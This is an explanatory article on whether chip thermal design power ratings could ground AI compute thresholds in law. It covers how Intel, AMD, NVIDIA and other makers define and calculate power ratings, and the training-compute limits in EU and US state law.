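# Thermal design power ratings as a basis for AI compute thresholds

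## What a chip's power rating is and what an AI compute threshold measures

Thermal design power (TDP) is the amount of heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must be able to remove in sustained operation. Chip makers publish a TDP for each of their chips, and engineers use it to choose heat sinks, fans and power supplies. Lawmakers have begun to regulate the most capable AI systems by the amount of computation that goes into them. A few proposals use electrical power instead, including a bill with a limit of 20 megawatts. Whether such a rule could be based on TDP depends on what TDP measures and what a compute threshold is for.

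Power is the rate at which energy is used. One watt (W) is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 700 W uses 700 joules every second. Energy is power multiplied by time, and for electricity it is usually measured in watt-hours. Over a full day, the same chip uses 16,800 watt-hours, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours. Cables, transformers and cooling plant must handle the power drawn at any moment, while electricity bills depend mostly on the energy used.

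Nearly all the electrical energy that enters a chip becomes heat as current flows through its transistors and wires, which resist it. A little leaves as signals to neighbouring components, which also turn it into heat. The cooling for a chip that draws 700 W therefore has to remove about 700 W of heat. If it removes less, the chip's temperature rises until the chip slows down, shuts off or fails.

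A chip turns the electricity it draws into heat, so people often read its TDP as a measure of power draw too. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes TDP as the manufacturer's rated maximum power draw. That is close, but a chip can briefly draw more than its TDP, and each manufacturer calculates TDP in its own way.

### From chip to building

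A figure for "the power of an H100" is incomplete without the level of hardware it refers to. The H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is an accelerator, a chip for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Its main server version is a module that holds the processor and its memory on a small board, and NVIDIA rates this module at 700 W.

Eight of these modules go into a node, or single server. Their ratings add up to 5.6 kilowatts (kW), but NVIDIA rates the whole node at 10.2 kW, the figure Newkirk and colleagues use as their reference. The other 4.6 kW allows for the rest of the server: memory, storage, network cards, fans, and the ordinary processors that coordinate the work. Several nodes share a rack, a tall cabinet with its own power supply and network switches. Four of these nodes would bring a rack to about 41 kW, not counting the switches.

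The facility that houses the racks also uses electricity for pumps, chillers and external fans, and loses some in distribution. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. PUE is always above 1.0. At a PUE of 1.3, each kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.3 kilowatt-hours of overhead. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the boundary between computing and overhead is a little arbitrary. Fans inside a server are behind the server's own meter, so they count as computing equipment even though they do the same job as the fans in the building.

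The choice of level matters a good deal for a legal limit. Here is how many H100s would fit under a hypothetical ceiling of 10 megawatts (MW), depending on which figure the law meant:

| Level | What the figure covers | Watts per H100 | H100s within 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module | Accelerator and its memory | 700 | about 14,300 |
| Node | Also processors, storage, network cards, server fans | 1,275 | about 7,800 |
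| Facility (PUE of 1.3) | Also building cooling and distribution losses | about 1,660 | about 6,000 |

All of these figures are ratings declared in advance. A facility also has a rated capacity, which is the power its operator has arranged to supply. This can exceed the combined rating of the equipment inside if the operator has left room to grow. Measured power, by contrast, is what an instrument reads while the machines run.

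Estimates often use rated figures because nobody kept the measurements. Newkirk and colleagues describe the usual shortcut for estimating the energy behind an AI model, which is to multiply GPU-hours (accelerators multiplied by hours of use) by the chip's TDP and an assumed PUE. Meta estimates the carbon footprint of its Llama models this way. For a million GPU-hours on H100s and a PUE of 1.1, the method gives 770 megawatt-hours. It overstates energy use by assuming that every accelerator runs at its full rating and understates it by leaving out the rest of the node, and these errors may not cancel.

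### FLOP, FLOP/s and two kinds of threshold

A FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of them, and the total is the model's training compute. FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and describes the speed of a chip or a cluster. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the speedometer reading.

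There are two common ways to arrive at the total. One starts from the model. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training data), so a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The other way starts from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × seconds of running × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

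Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak performance that a real workload achieves. Suppose an H100 has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that. A single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while about 32,000 chips would need ninety days. At the node rating of 1,275 W per chip, those 32,000 chips would account for about 41 MW before any building overhead.

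A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or of computing capacity, above which a legal duty or ban applies. It can be a total for one training run, measured in FLOP, which attaches the duty to a model and its developer. It can also be a capacity, measured in FLOP/s, which attaches the duty to a chip or cluster regardless of how its owner uses it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both kinds, requiring reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s on the figures above. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025.

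Power is the rate of energy use, just as FLOP/s is the rate of computation. A rating in watts is therefore similar to a capacity threshold, and it can't by itself replace a limit on the total FLOP used in a training run. The developer in the example could use half the chips for twice as long and reach the same 10^26 operations with only about 20 MW.

### The training-compute thresholds now in law

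Two limits on training compute are in force in December 2026, one in the European Union and one in California.

The EU sets the lower threshold, at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's science service, explains that under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above this threshold is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or surpasses the most advanced models. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act also provides for updating the threshold as the technology changes.

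These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The EU amended the Act in May 2026 to address problems such as missing technical standards, and postponed its deadlines for high-risk AI systems, which fall under separate chapters.

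California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "frontier models", which it defines as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a model can cross the threshold after its main training has ended. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

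New York and Illinois have enacted the same 10^26 figure, but neither law is in force yet. New York's original act also required that the computation cost more than $100 million. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that dropped the cost test and moved the start date to 1 January 2027 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It starts on the same day as New York's, but its requirements to publish a safety framework and submit to independent audits don't apply until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). There is no federal counterpart, and Congress had still not enacted a comprehensive AI law as of September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026).

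These laws use computation as a stand-in for what a model can do, and none treats it as harmful in itself. Erben and colleagues give four reasons for this choice: more training compute has generally meant more capable models, developers can estimate the total before training starts, outsiders can in principle verify it, and its cost keeps small developers out of scope. They also report that the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now gain capability by letting models compute for longer when they answer and by training on data generated by other models, which makes it harder to decide which operations belong in a model's total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard for measuring training compute existed at the time of writing. Most estimates covered only the final run of the main training phase, whereas the EU's count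 also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

### Why a regulator might want watts instead

Power figures look easier to obtain than a count of training operations, which is kept in the developer's own records and depends on what the developer decides to include. Chip makers publish the TDP on datasheets, so anyone who knows which chips a company owns, and how many, can add up the ratings. Utilities already meter electricity for billing. The operator of a site that needs tens of megawatts has to arrange a grid connection and usually needs planning consent or environmental permits, so public bodies may have a figure for the site's capacity before any servers are installed. With a limit in watts, the regulator also doesn't have to settle which operations belong to which model.

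A power threshold would use power as a proxy for training compute, which is itself an imperfect guide to capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that, every nine months, better algorithms contribute as much as doubling the training budget would. It recommends that lawmakers use a compute threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. A power threshold would inherit this weakness and add any error in estimating operations from watts. How much error is tolerable depends on what the threshold is used for. A rough estimate can be good enough for requiring a site to register but not for imposing a ban.

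Three questions decide whether a particular power figure is good enough to write into law:

1. **Does the number mean the same thing for every maker?** If two companies rate identical hardware by different methods, a limit in watts treats them unequally, and a company near the line has a reason to prefer the more convenient method.
2. **Does it track computation?** The law's interest is in operations. A figure that stays put while the chip behind it becomes several times faster will let through more computation every year, unless somebody keeps revising the limit.
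3. **Can someone other than the maker check it?** A regulator who can't test a declared figure has to take it on trust from a company with a commercial interest in the answer.

California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department must aim for definitions that are simple to apply, that tell developers before training begins whether the law will cover them, and that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". A definition based on the sum of chips' datasheet power ratings would be simple and give early notice, but verification would depend on the chip maker's test methods rather than the AI developer's records.

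## How processor makers calculate thermal design power

According to Intel's *Performance Index* (2025), a guide to its processors' specifications, "there is no industry standard for TDP". Intel and AMD have both published a good deal about how they calculate TDP for central processors, the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system and most of its programs. AMD starts with a cooler and works backwards to the rating, while Intel starts with a chip running a demanding program.

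### AMD's formula

AMD's formula has three inputs, and Appuals' *How Processor TDP Ratings Can Be Misleading* gives the company's definition of each:

TDP = (case temperature − ambient temperature) / thermal resistance of the cooler

Case temperature is the highest temperature, in °C, that the processor's metal lid (the "case") can reach while the chip still achieves its rated performance. Ambient temperature is the highest temperature that the air entering the cooler's fan can reach while the chip still achieves that performance. Thermal resistance, in °C per watt, is how much warmer than the air the lid must be for the cooler to remove one watt of heat, so a better cooler has a lower resistance. Dividing a temperature difference by this resistance gives watts.

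In 2019 AMD gave its inputs for several Ryzen desktop processors to Gamers Nexus, a hardware review outlet. For the Ryzen 9 3900X, AMD assumed a lid at 61.8 °C, air at 42 °C and a cooler with a resistance of 0.189 °C/W:

(61.8 − 42) / 0.189 ≈ 105 W

For one of its 65 W chips, AMD assumed a hotter lid and a much weaker cooler:

(69.3 − 42) / 0.420 = 65 W

If the 3900X's rating assumed a 0.25 °C/W cooler and nothing else changed, the formula would give 19.8 / 0.25, or about 79 W, even though the chip would draw the same electricity for the same work. With the original cooler, lowering the assumed air temperature from 42 °C to 35 °C raises the rating to about 142 W.

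The formula includes no electrical measurements, such as current or voltage. AMD's engineers presumably choose the inputs with the chip's real power draw in mind, but the formula does not require them to. Because AMD can change all three values from chip to chip, Appuals concludes that makers choose a TDP more than they calculate it.

A company that makes coolers can still use the formula to calculate the thermal resistance its cooler needs. If AMD asks for 105 W of cooling with a lid at 61.8 °C and air at 42 °C, the cooler needs a resistance of 0.189 °C/W or less.

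AMD restricts the electricity a chip draws through a separate power limit for the socket, which the chip's firmware enforces. AnandTech lists this limit as 88 W for chips with a 65 W TDP and 142 W for chips with a 105 W TDP, both about 1.35 times the TDP. AMD confirmed that multiple in May 2022, after confusing TDP with the power limit for its new AM5 socket. It had presented 170 W as both the socket's highest TDP and the most power a chip in it could draw, Bonshor reported in *AMD Corrects Socket AM5 Power Specifications* (2022). The correct power limit was 230 W.

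A 3900X that draws 142 W gives off about 142 W of heat, 37 W above its rating, and nearly all of it leaves through the cooler. In 42 °C air, the cooler can remove this much heat if the lid settles near 69 °C, instead of the 61.8 °C it would reach at 105 W. In 35 °C air, the lid would stay at 61.8 °C even at 142 W. The 105 W rating is therefore the heat flow under one set of assumed conditions, and a chip in a cool room with a good cooler can exceed it indefinitely.

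AMD's earlier definitions were closer to an electrical maximum. In an Athlon 64 datasheet, AMD (2006) measured TDP at the highest case temperature and the highest current, and counted all the power the chip dissipated. In a desktop datasheet, AMD (2010) defined it as the most power a chip can draw for a "thermally significant period" while running "commercially useful software", which excludes brief peaks and artificial stress tests. In a server datasheet from the same year, AMD (2010) separately defined "Max Power" as the highest sustained power at normal voltage and the maximum permitted temperature.

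The published numbers didn't always follow the published definition either. In *Testing the latest x86 rack servers and low power server CPUs*, De Gelas (2009) found that AMD's TDP for server chips was in practice almost equal to the electrical maximum (current times voltage). AMD's definition, which referred to useful software, described Intel's ratings better than AMD's own. A law that adopted "TDP as stated by the manufacturer" in 2006 would have referred to a noticeably different quantity by 2019, even without being amended.

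### Intel's base frequency and turbo

Intel defines TDP as the average power a processor dissipates at its base frequency, with all its cores (separate processing units) active, under a demanding workload that Intel chooses. The base frequency is the clock speed that Intel guarantees the chip can sustain within its TDP. According to AnandTech's *Going For Power*, Intel's figure represents power inside the chip during long, heavy use, while AMD's is closer to a cooling requirement for a given cooler. Two chips rated at 105 W, one from each company, may therefore draw quite different amounts of power.

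Modern processors often run faster than their base frequency, because their firmware raises the clock speed when the chip is below its temperature and power limits. Intel calls this turbo. Higher speeds generally need higher voltage, and the power a chip uses to switch its transistors rises roughly with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. If a chip runs 20 per cent faster and needs 10 per cent more voltage, its switching power rises by about 45 per cent, an increase that a rating at base frequency doesn't include.

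Cutress's *Talking TDP, Turbo and Overclocking* (2019), an interview with the Intel engineer Guy Therien, explains how the firmware controls it. Three settings matter:

- PL1 is the long-term power limit, which Intel normally sets equal to the TDP.
- PL2 is a higher limit for short bursts.
- Tau is the time, in seconds, over which the firmware enforces the long-term limit.

The firmware keeps a moving average of recent power draw that gives the latest readings the most weight. While this average is below PL1, the chip may draw up to PL2. Once the average reaches PL1, the firmware lowers the clock speed to hold it there. A chip that has been idle has a low average, so it can run fast for a while before the limit takes effect.

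In a simplified version of this calculation, where the chip starts from zero power and then draws PL2 continuously, the burst lasts:

time = tau × ln(PL2 / (PL2 − PL1))

A chip with a long-term limit of 55 W, a burst limit of 157 W and a tau of 28 seconds can draw 157 W for about 12 seconds before it has to slow down.

Intel lets computer and motherboard makers change both PL2 and tau. Cutress had seen motherboards with PL2 set as high as 999 W and tau at 4,096 seconds. Therien told him that chips with these settings were still running within Intel's specification, because the changes don't require turning on the chip's overclocking flag. With tau at 4,096 seconds, the chip in the example could draw 157 W for nearly half an hour if its cooling could remove the heat, though its TDP would still be 55 W.

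Therien also described two processors, rated at 65 W and 95 W, that can both briefly draw 200 W. If their turbo speeds are equal and a task ends before the long-term power limit takes effect, both processors get the same score.

Intel replaced TDP with two figures, Processor Base Power and Maximum Turbo Power, starting with its 12th-generation Core processors. TechPowerUp's *Intel Core i9 12900K Alder Lake Tested at Various Power Limits* quotes the definitions. Processor Base Power, which is close to the old TDP, is the time-averaged power that the processor dissipates at base frequency under a workload that Intel specifies. Maximum Turbo Power is the most that the processor can dissipate for longer than a second, within its current and temperature controls. For example, Intel gives its 12th-generation HX laptop processors a base power of 55 W and a turbo power of 157 W, nearly three times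 as much.

Publishing both numbers is more honest than publishing only the lower one, but a law that set a limit on "TDP" would have to specify which figure replaces it. CNX Software's *TDP (Thermal Design Power) vs PBP (Processor Base Power)* notes that Intel's product database still showed TDP for older chips but had no such entry for the new ones. Intel treats base power as the successor to TDP on a support page last reviewed in April 2023.

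The same page also defines TDP differently, as "the power consumption under the maximum theoretical load". That can't be right as written, because Intel later acknowledges there that turbo and some workloads can exceed the TDP for a limited time. Therien told Cutress that Intel deliberately uses a workload below the theoretical worst case.

### What the maker decides

A TDP depends on at least five decisions that a reader can't recover from the number itself.

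The first is the workload. A "power virus" is engineers' term for a program that makes every transistor switch on every tick of the clock, and real programs rarely come close to that. Therien said a highly complex program might draw many tens of watts more than a simple loop that keeps the chip busy. Intel's test workload is a high percentage of the worst case, but Therien didn't give the percentage. He said it might change from one generation to the next, so two generations of Intel processors with the same rating may have undergone different tests. Intel's (2026) datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors refers to a "near worst case commercially available workload", which Intel chooses itself.

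Transistors leak more current when they are hot, so a chip running the same program draws more power at 90 °C than at 50 °C. For this reason, Intel rates its chips at the maximum temperature of the silicon. AMD's formula directly includes the temperatures of the chip's lid and the surrounding air, and each degree of difference between them adds about 5 W to the 3900X's rating.

The maker also has to choose the clock speed at which to rate the chip. Intel's HX chips would have a TDP of 55 W under the old definition but 157 W if rated in turbo. AMD refers to "rated performance", which Appuals takes to mean anywhere between the base and boost clocks, without the extra speed the chip can add when conditions are good.

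The TDP also includes a safety margin. Manufacturing isn't perfectly uniform, so some chips of the same model need more power than others for the same work. Therien said that Intel sets the TDP so that not one processor in an order of a million exceeds it, and that many are "nowhere close" to it. According to De Gelas in 2009, Intel's engineers measured the power draw of hundreds of commercial programs, ignored peaks too short to matter for cooling, averaged the rest and added a small percentage as a further allowance. The combined rating of 10,000 identical processors is therefore a sum of near-worst cases, at least for operation at base frequency.

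Makers often give one rating to a whole family of chips. The 55 W base power and 157 W turbo power apply to five HX models with 12 to 16 cores and base speeds from 2.0 to 2.5 GHz on their faster cores. AMD gave the same 105 W TDP to the Ryzen 7 3800X, the Ryzen 9 3900X and the Ryzen 9 3950X, which have 8, 12 and 16 cores. Shared ratings let motherboard and cooler companies design for a few power classes instead of dozens of individual models.

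The difference between two TDP ratings can also be misleading. The Ryzen 7 3700X and 3800X both have eight cores, but their TDPs are 65 W and 105 W. Sandhu (2019), in *AMD Ryzen 7 3800X*, ran both under a full load from the 3D graphics program Blender and found that the 3800X drew only 18 W more. A rule based on TDP would nevertheless count the 3800X as 62 per cent larger.

### Several ratings for one chip

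In 2007 AMD began to publish average CPU power alongside TDP for its Opteron server processors. One processor could have an average CPU power of 75 W and a TDP of 115 W.

AMD intended the new figure, average CPU power, for data centre operators, who need to budget for electricity. Silicon Semiconductor describes it as the power a processor uses while running a set of typical, demanding commercial workloads. According to HP's *The AMD processor roadmap for industry-standard servers*, AMD built special motherboards that could measure the processor's power separately from that of the rest of the board. Average CPU power was therefore based on electrical measurements, unlike the TDP formula AMD gave out in 2019. AMD said the two ratings "will coexist" in a question-and-answer page quoted by TechPowerUp.

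De Gelas liked the aim of AMD's method but criticized the calculation. AMD took the geometric mean of the results from four benchmarks, which is never higher than the ordinary average. One of the four, Stream, mainly tests memory and puts little load on the processor. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than the choice of mean. If the four readings were 40, 80, 80 and 100 W, the ordinary average would be 75 W and the geometric mean about 71 W. Leaving out the light 40 W test would raise the ordinary average to about 87 W.

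In 2013, Intel introduced a similar rating, scenario design power, for some of its low-power Y-series processors. Intel based it on average power draw during a mix of benchmarks meant to resemble everyday use. This let Intel promote processors as 7 W even though their TDP was higher.

Configurable TDP lets a computer maker raise or lower a chip's base frequency and TDP within a range that Intel publishes, depending on the cooling in the machine. Intel's current Core Series 3 datasheet (2026) lists the same processor at 10 W, 15 W and 28 W, with its fastest cores at 1.0, 1.5 and 2.5 GHz. In its advice on writing tenders, Intel suggests that a buyer who wants a 15 W chip could accept one with a range of 12 to 28 W. To determine a chip's rating, a regulator would therefore need to know both its model and how the computer maker configured it.

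The choice of rating would make a considerable difference to a limit in watts. The table applies a hypothetical limit of 1 MW to the processors alone:

| Processor | Lower figure | Higher figure | Chips within 1 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Opteron | 75 W average CPU power | 115 W TDP | 13,300 or 8,700 |
| AMD Ryzen 9 3900X | 105 W TDP | 142 W socket power limit | 9,500 or 7,000 |
| Intel 12th-generation HX | 55 W base power | 157 W turbo power | 18,200 or 6,400 |
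| Intel Core Series 3 | 10 W lowest configurable power | 28 W highest configurable power | 100,000 or 35,700 |

AMD's choice between two legitimate figures for the Opteron, an ordinary server processor, would have changed the number of chips under the limit by about half. Laptop chips are a less relevant example because nobody would build a large AI cluster from them, and accelerators have their own ratings.

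### The makers' defence

Intel and AMD both describe TDP as guidance for designing cooling. Intel says on its support page that TDP is meant to help system builders choose a suitable cooler, and it warned in a thermal guide for its Xeon 5400 server processors that "TDP is not the maximum power". AMD defines TDP by the chip's thermal output and the cooling it needs to achieve its rated performance. On this view, people who complain that a chip draws more than its TDP have misread the specification.

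This defence is reasonable on engineering grounds. A block of metal takes time to heat up, so a cooler can absorb a burst of 157 W for a few seconds even if it cannot remove 157 W continuously. Designing every laptop for its highest momentary draw would make it heavier and noisier for little benefit. A cooling target should ignore short peaks, and the maker has to choose some typical heavy workload to set it.

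Intel and AMD have both used TDP to indicate power draw, contrary to Appuals's statement that the companies never claimed it was meant to do so. On its support page, Intel answers a question about how to find a processor's power requirements by referring users to the published TDP. In a guide to its Opteron 4200 processors, AMD claimed the lowest known power per core of any server processor of its type in March 2012. It divided a 35 W TDP by eight cores to get 4.375 W, and compared this with 8.75 W per core for an Intel chip with a 70 W TDP. The comparison treats TDP as power consumption and assumes that the two companies' ratings are comparable.

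TDP can still help estimate electricity use. Green Coding's *TDP and ACP for energy estimation in processors* reports that TDP was a very good indicator of a whole system's energy use when included in a machine-learning model. This is plausible because a processor rated at 200 W will usually consume more than one rated at 35 W. The model could also learn from other information about each machine, and a statistical estimate can tolerate errors on individual chips that a legal limit can't.

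Intel has been moving away from single ratings. It calls TDP and base frequency "legacy, irrelevant constructs" in the *Performance Index*, and on a support page from March 2024 it describes single-value specifications as obsolete because a modern processor operates over a wide range of speeds and power levels. De Gelas argued in 2009 that no power rating would make much sense to server buyers until an independent third party defined precisely how to determine it. A legislature that wanted to use TDP would have to specify at least the workload, the temperatures and the clock state itself, or adopt somebody else's test.

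## How AI accelerators are rated

An AI accelerator's thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat its cooling system must remove, is usually also the limit on its sustained power draw. NVIDIA's H100, for example, has a TDP of 700 W, and its firmware slows the chip down as its draw approaches 700 W. Intel's and AMD's desktop processors can draw far more than their TDP because their firmware enforces a separate, higher limit.

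A power cap is more useful to a lawmaker than a cooling guideline because it applies no matter what program the owner runs. But caps are easy to change, since makers sell closely related chips with different limits and often let customers lower them. For some of the newest accelerators, makers publish no figure.

### How firmware holds a chip to its limit

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EnergAIzer*, divide a GPU's power draw into three parts. Components on the board use a constant amount, and transistors leak some current even when idle. The rest is dynamic power, which transistors use when they switch:

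dynamic power = α × C × V² × f

Here f is the clock frequency, V is the voltage and C is a constant for the hardware. The activity factor, α, is roughly the fraction of time that a given part of the chip is busy. The program determines α, and the firmware controls V and f.

To keep the total under the limit, the firmware repeats a short loop while the chip runs:

1. It reads the chip's power draw.
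2. It compares the reading with the power limit.
3. If there is work waiting and power to spare, it raises the clock frequency, along with the voltage if the higher frequency needs it.
4. If the draw is close to the limit, it lowers both until the total fits.

Dynamic voltage and frequency scaling adjusts a chip's voltage and clock frequency to control its power use. Lowering the frequency by 10 per cent and the voltage by 5 per cent cuts dynamic power by about 19 per cent, so a chip can produce considerably less heat with a modest loss of speed.

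Programs differ in how much power they need at the same clock speed. Lee and colleagues compared pairs of matrix multiplications, the basic operation of AI models, on NVIDIA GPUs. Two of the multiplications took about the same time and split the work into the same number of blocks, but one drew 197 W and the other 236 W. The 197 W multiplication read more of its data from the chip's cache, a small store near the arithmetic units, and less from main memory, which takes more energy to access.

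A saving like that lets a chip that is already at its limit run faster. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, demonstrated this on four H100s from different parts of the world, so that a quirk of one chip or production batch wouldn't mislead them. Their test program was FlashAttention, which handles the attention step in language models. Normally each of the chip's processing units loads its own copy of the data. They changed the program so that two neighbouring units could share a single load.

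The modified program ran about 1.5 per cent faster in one configuration and 3 per cent faster in a larger one. The arithmetic units were no busier than before. In one of the larger tests, they were active 95.9 per cent of the time without sharing and 95.8 per cent with it. But the clock speed rose in proportion to the gain, because moving less data freed some of the 700 W and the firmware used it to run the processing units faster.

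Sharing among four or eight units raised the clock speed further, but the program didn't speed up to match. NVIDIA disables defective parts of each chip, and the resulting layout lets only 120 of the H100's 132 processing units work at once in groups that large.

A gain of 3 per cent is small, but FlashAttention already makes very good use of the hardware. Kuruppu and colleagues found a much larger effect on Wormhole, a Tenstorrent accelerator with a power limit of 85 W per chip. Wormhole has 64 cores and can multiply numbers in a precise mode, which passes them through the multiplier several times, or a rougher mode, which passes them through once. In the precise mode, the chip reached 85 W with half its cores active. With all 64 active, the firmware cut the clock to 57 per cent of its normal speed, and throughput levelled off at about 31 trillion FLOP/s. In the rougher mode, the clock fell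 only to 86 per cent, and throughput reached about 60 trillion FLOP/s.

At the same 85 W, the accelerator therefore performed nearly twice as many operations in its lower-precision mode as in its higher-precision mode. Lower-precision operations are less useful, but a law that counts FLOP may treat both kinds the same.

NVIDIA offers customers the technique that worked on the H100 in the form of power profiles, which are preset configurations for particular kinds of work. For the H100's successor, the B200, with a limit of 1,000 W, NVIDIA describes profiles that cut power to the parts of the chip that aren't limiting a program's speed and raise the clock speed of the parts that are. This increases performance by 2 to 3 per cent with no change in total power.

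### What the makers publish

Most of the ratings below come from the manufacturers' own documents. NVIDIA's H200 datasheet (2023) gives a maximum TDP of "up to 700W (configurable)", the same as for the H100. AMD prefers the term TBP, where the B stands for board, and uses it for the MI350P, a card that plugs into an ordinary server (AMD, 2026). *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) lists figures for Google's and Amazon's chips, with vendor specifications cited as the source. The Wormhole limit comes from Kuruppu and colleagues.

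| Chip | Published figure | Name for it | What it covers | Can the customer change it? | Workload disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | Up to 700 W | Max TDP | Module | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA H100 PCIe | 350 W | Max TDP; total board power | Plug-in card | Yes, down to 200 W | No |
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | Up to 700 W | Max TDP | Module | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,000 W | TDP | Not stated | Yes, with power profiles | No |
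| NVIDIA Rubin | No rating in datasheet; 1,800 W in chart footnotes | "Power" | Not stated | Yes, with power settings | No |
| AMD MI350X | 1,000 W | Typical board power | Module | Not stated | No |
| AMD MI355X | 1,400 W | Maximum TBP; typical board power | Module | Not stated | No |
| AMD MI350P | 600 W | Maximum TBP | Plug-in card | Yes, down to 450 W | No |
| AMD MI455X | No official rating | None | None | Not stated | No |
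| Google TPU v5e | 230 W, per Gao and colleagues | TDP | Chip | Not stated | No |
| Google TPU v6 (Trillium) | 350 W, per Gao and colleagues | TDP | Chip | Not stated | No |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 300 W, per Gao and colleagues | TDP | Chip | Not stated | No |
| Tenstorrent Wormhole | 85 W, per Kuruppu and colleagues | TDP limit | One of two chips on a card | Not stated | No |

The names of the power ratings are the least reliable part of the table. AMD lists the MI355X's 1,400 W as "Maximum TBP" in its datasheet and as "Typical Board Power" on its product page, but typical power should be lower than maximum power unless the chip always runs at its limit.

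Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Instinct MI355X accelerator will reportedly consume 1,400 watts* combines typical and peak power in one rating, listing the chip's typical board power as "1400W Peak". The figure on AMD's product page is probably also a maximum, since AMD writes elsewhere that liquid cooling lets the chip consume "up to 1400W".

NVIDIA has also mixed the two ideas. Its *HGX H100 PCF Summary*, a carbon footprint statement, gives 5,600 W as the "typical power consumption" of a board with eight H100s. That is exactly eight times each module's 700 W maximum, so it includes no power for the switch chips that connect the modules. The trade site Wccftech uses another label, "Max power (TGP)", for NVIDIA's recent chips. A law that referred to "maximum power as published by the manufacturer" would leave room for dispute over whether a "typical" figure counts.

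The makers are clearer about which hardware the figure covers. AMD gives the MI355X's figure "per module", and NVIDIA's "total board power" for the H100 PCIe refers to the whole card. Both terms imply that the figure includes the memory and the voltage regulators, which convert the incoming supply to the low voltage the chip needs, though neither company lists the components included.

AMD also publishes some of the cooling conditions for the MI355X. The coolant must enter at 43 °C or below, and AMD recommends a flow of 2.1 litres a minute for each module. At that flow, 1,400 W of heat would warm the coolant by about 10 °C. A cooling engineer can use these figures, and a regulator's engineer could check that they are consistent.

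### How much the missing methods matter

NVIDIA defines TDP as "a specified power level used for thermal and infrastructure planning" and adds that it is "not a prediction of observed workload power". This definition doesn't describe how NVIDIA determines the number. The datasheets don't name a test program or give the period over which the firmware averages power before it reacts.

A secret test program is a serious problem for anyone interpreting a processor's rating, because the choice of program helps to determine the rating. The secrecy matters less for an accelerator with an enforced power limit. If the owner runs a more demanding workload than NVIDIA's engineers had in mind, the H100 slows down and stays near 700 W, so an outsider can understand what the rating means without knowing the original workload.

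Accelerator ratings are also more comparable across makers than processor ratings. NVIDIA's 700 W for the H100 and AMD's 1,000 W for the MI350X both describe a module with its memory, and both are upper limits on sustained draw. A 105 W rating on an Intel processor is much less comparable to a 105 W rating on an AMD processor. NVIDIA and AMD do not disclose how they rate their accelerators, but the results are broadly compatible, contrary to the criticism that makers' methods are incompatible.

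An enforced limit also makes the rating harder to manipulate, because an accelerator maker that lowers the limit makes the chip slower under heavy work. AMD, by contrast, could lower a desktop processor's TDP by assuming a weaker cooler in its formula, without changing how the chip runs.

The loss of performance may be small enough to accept, however. According to NVIDIA's comparison for the B200, its training profiles reduce a data centre's power use by 5 per cent and performance by 1 per cent, while its inference profiles reduce power use by 8 per cent and performance by 3 per cent. Lowering the clock speed alone would cut performance by 10 per cent to save 5 per cent of power. A company just above a threshold set in watts could use a profile to get below it and lose almost no computing capacity.

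### Several limits for one product

NVIDIA's H100 comes in versions with different power limits. The SXM module has a limit of 700 W and the PCIe card 350 W, so a ceiling of 1 MW on accelerators alone would allow about 1,400 modules or 2,900 cards. The card's owner can set its limit as low as 200 W, and the limit drops to 310 W when the card runs from a power cable in a 300 W mode. NVIDIA gives a range of 300 to 350 W for the card in the H100 datasheet.

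Closely related products can also differ in how they are cooled. AMD offers the air-cooled MI350X at 1,000 W and the liquid-cooled MI355X at 1,400 W. They have the same memory capacity and number of transistors. The MI355X's power limit is 40 per cent higher, but its peak 16-bit arithmetic speed is only about 9 per cent higher. AMD also mentions an air-cooled option for the MI355X but gives no separate power figure for it.

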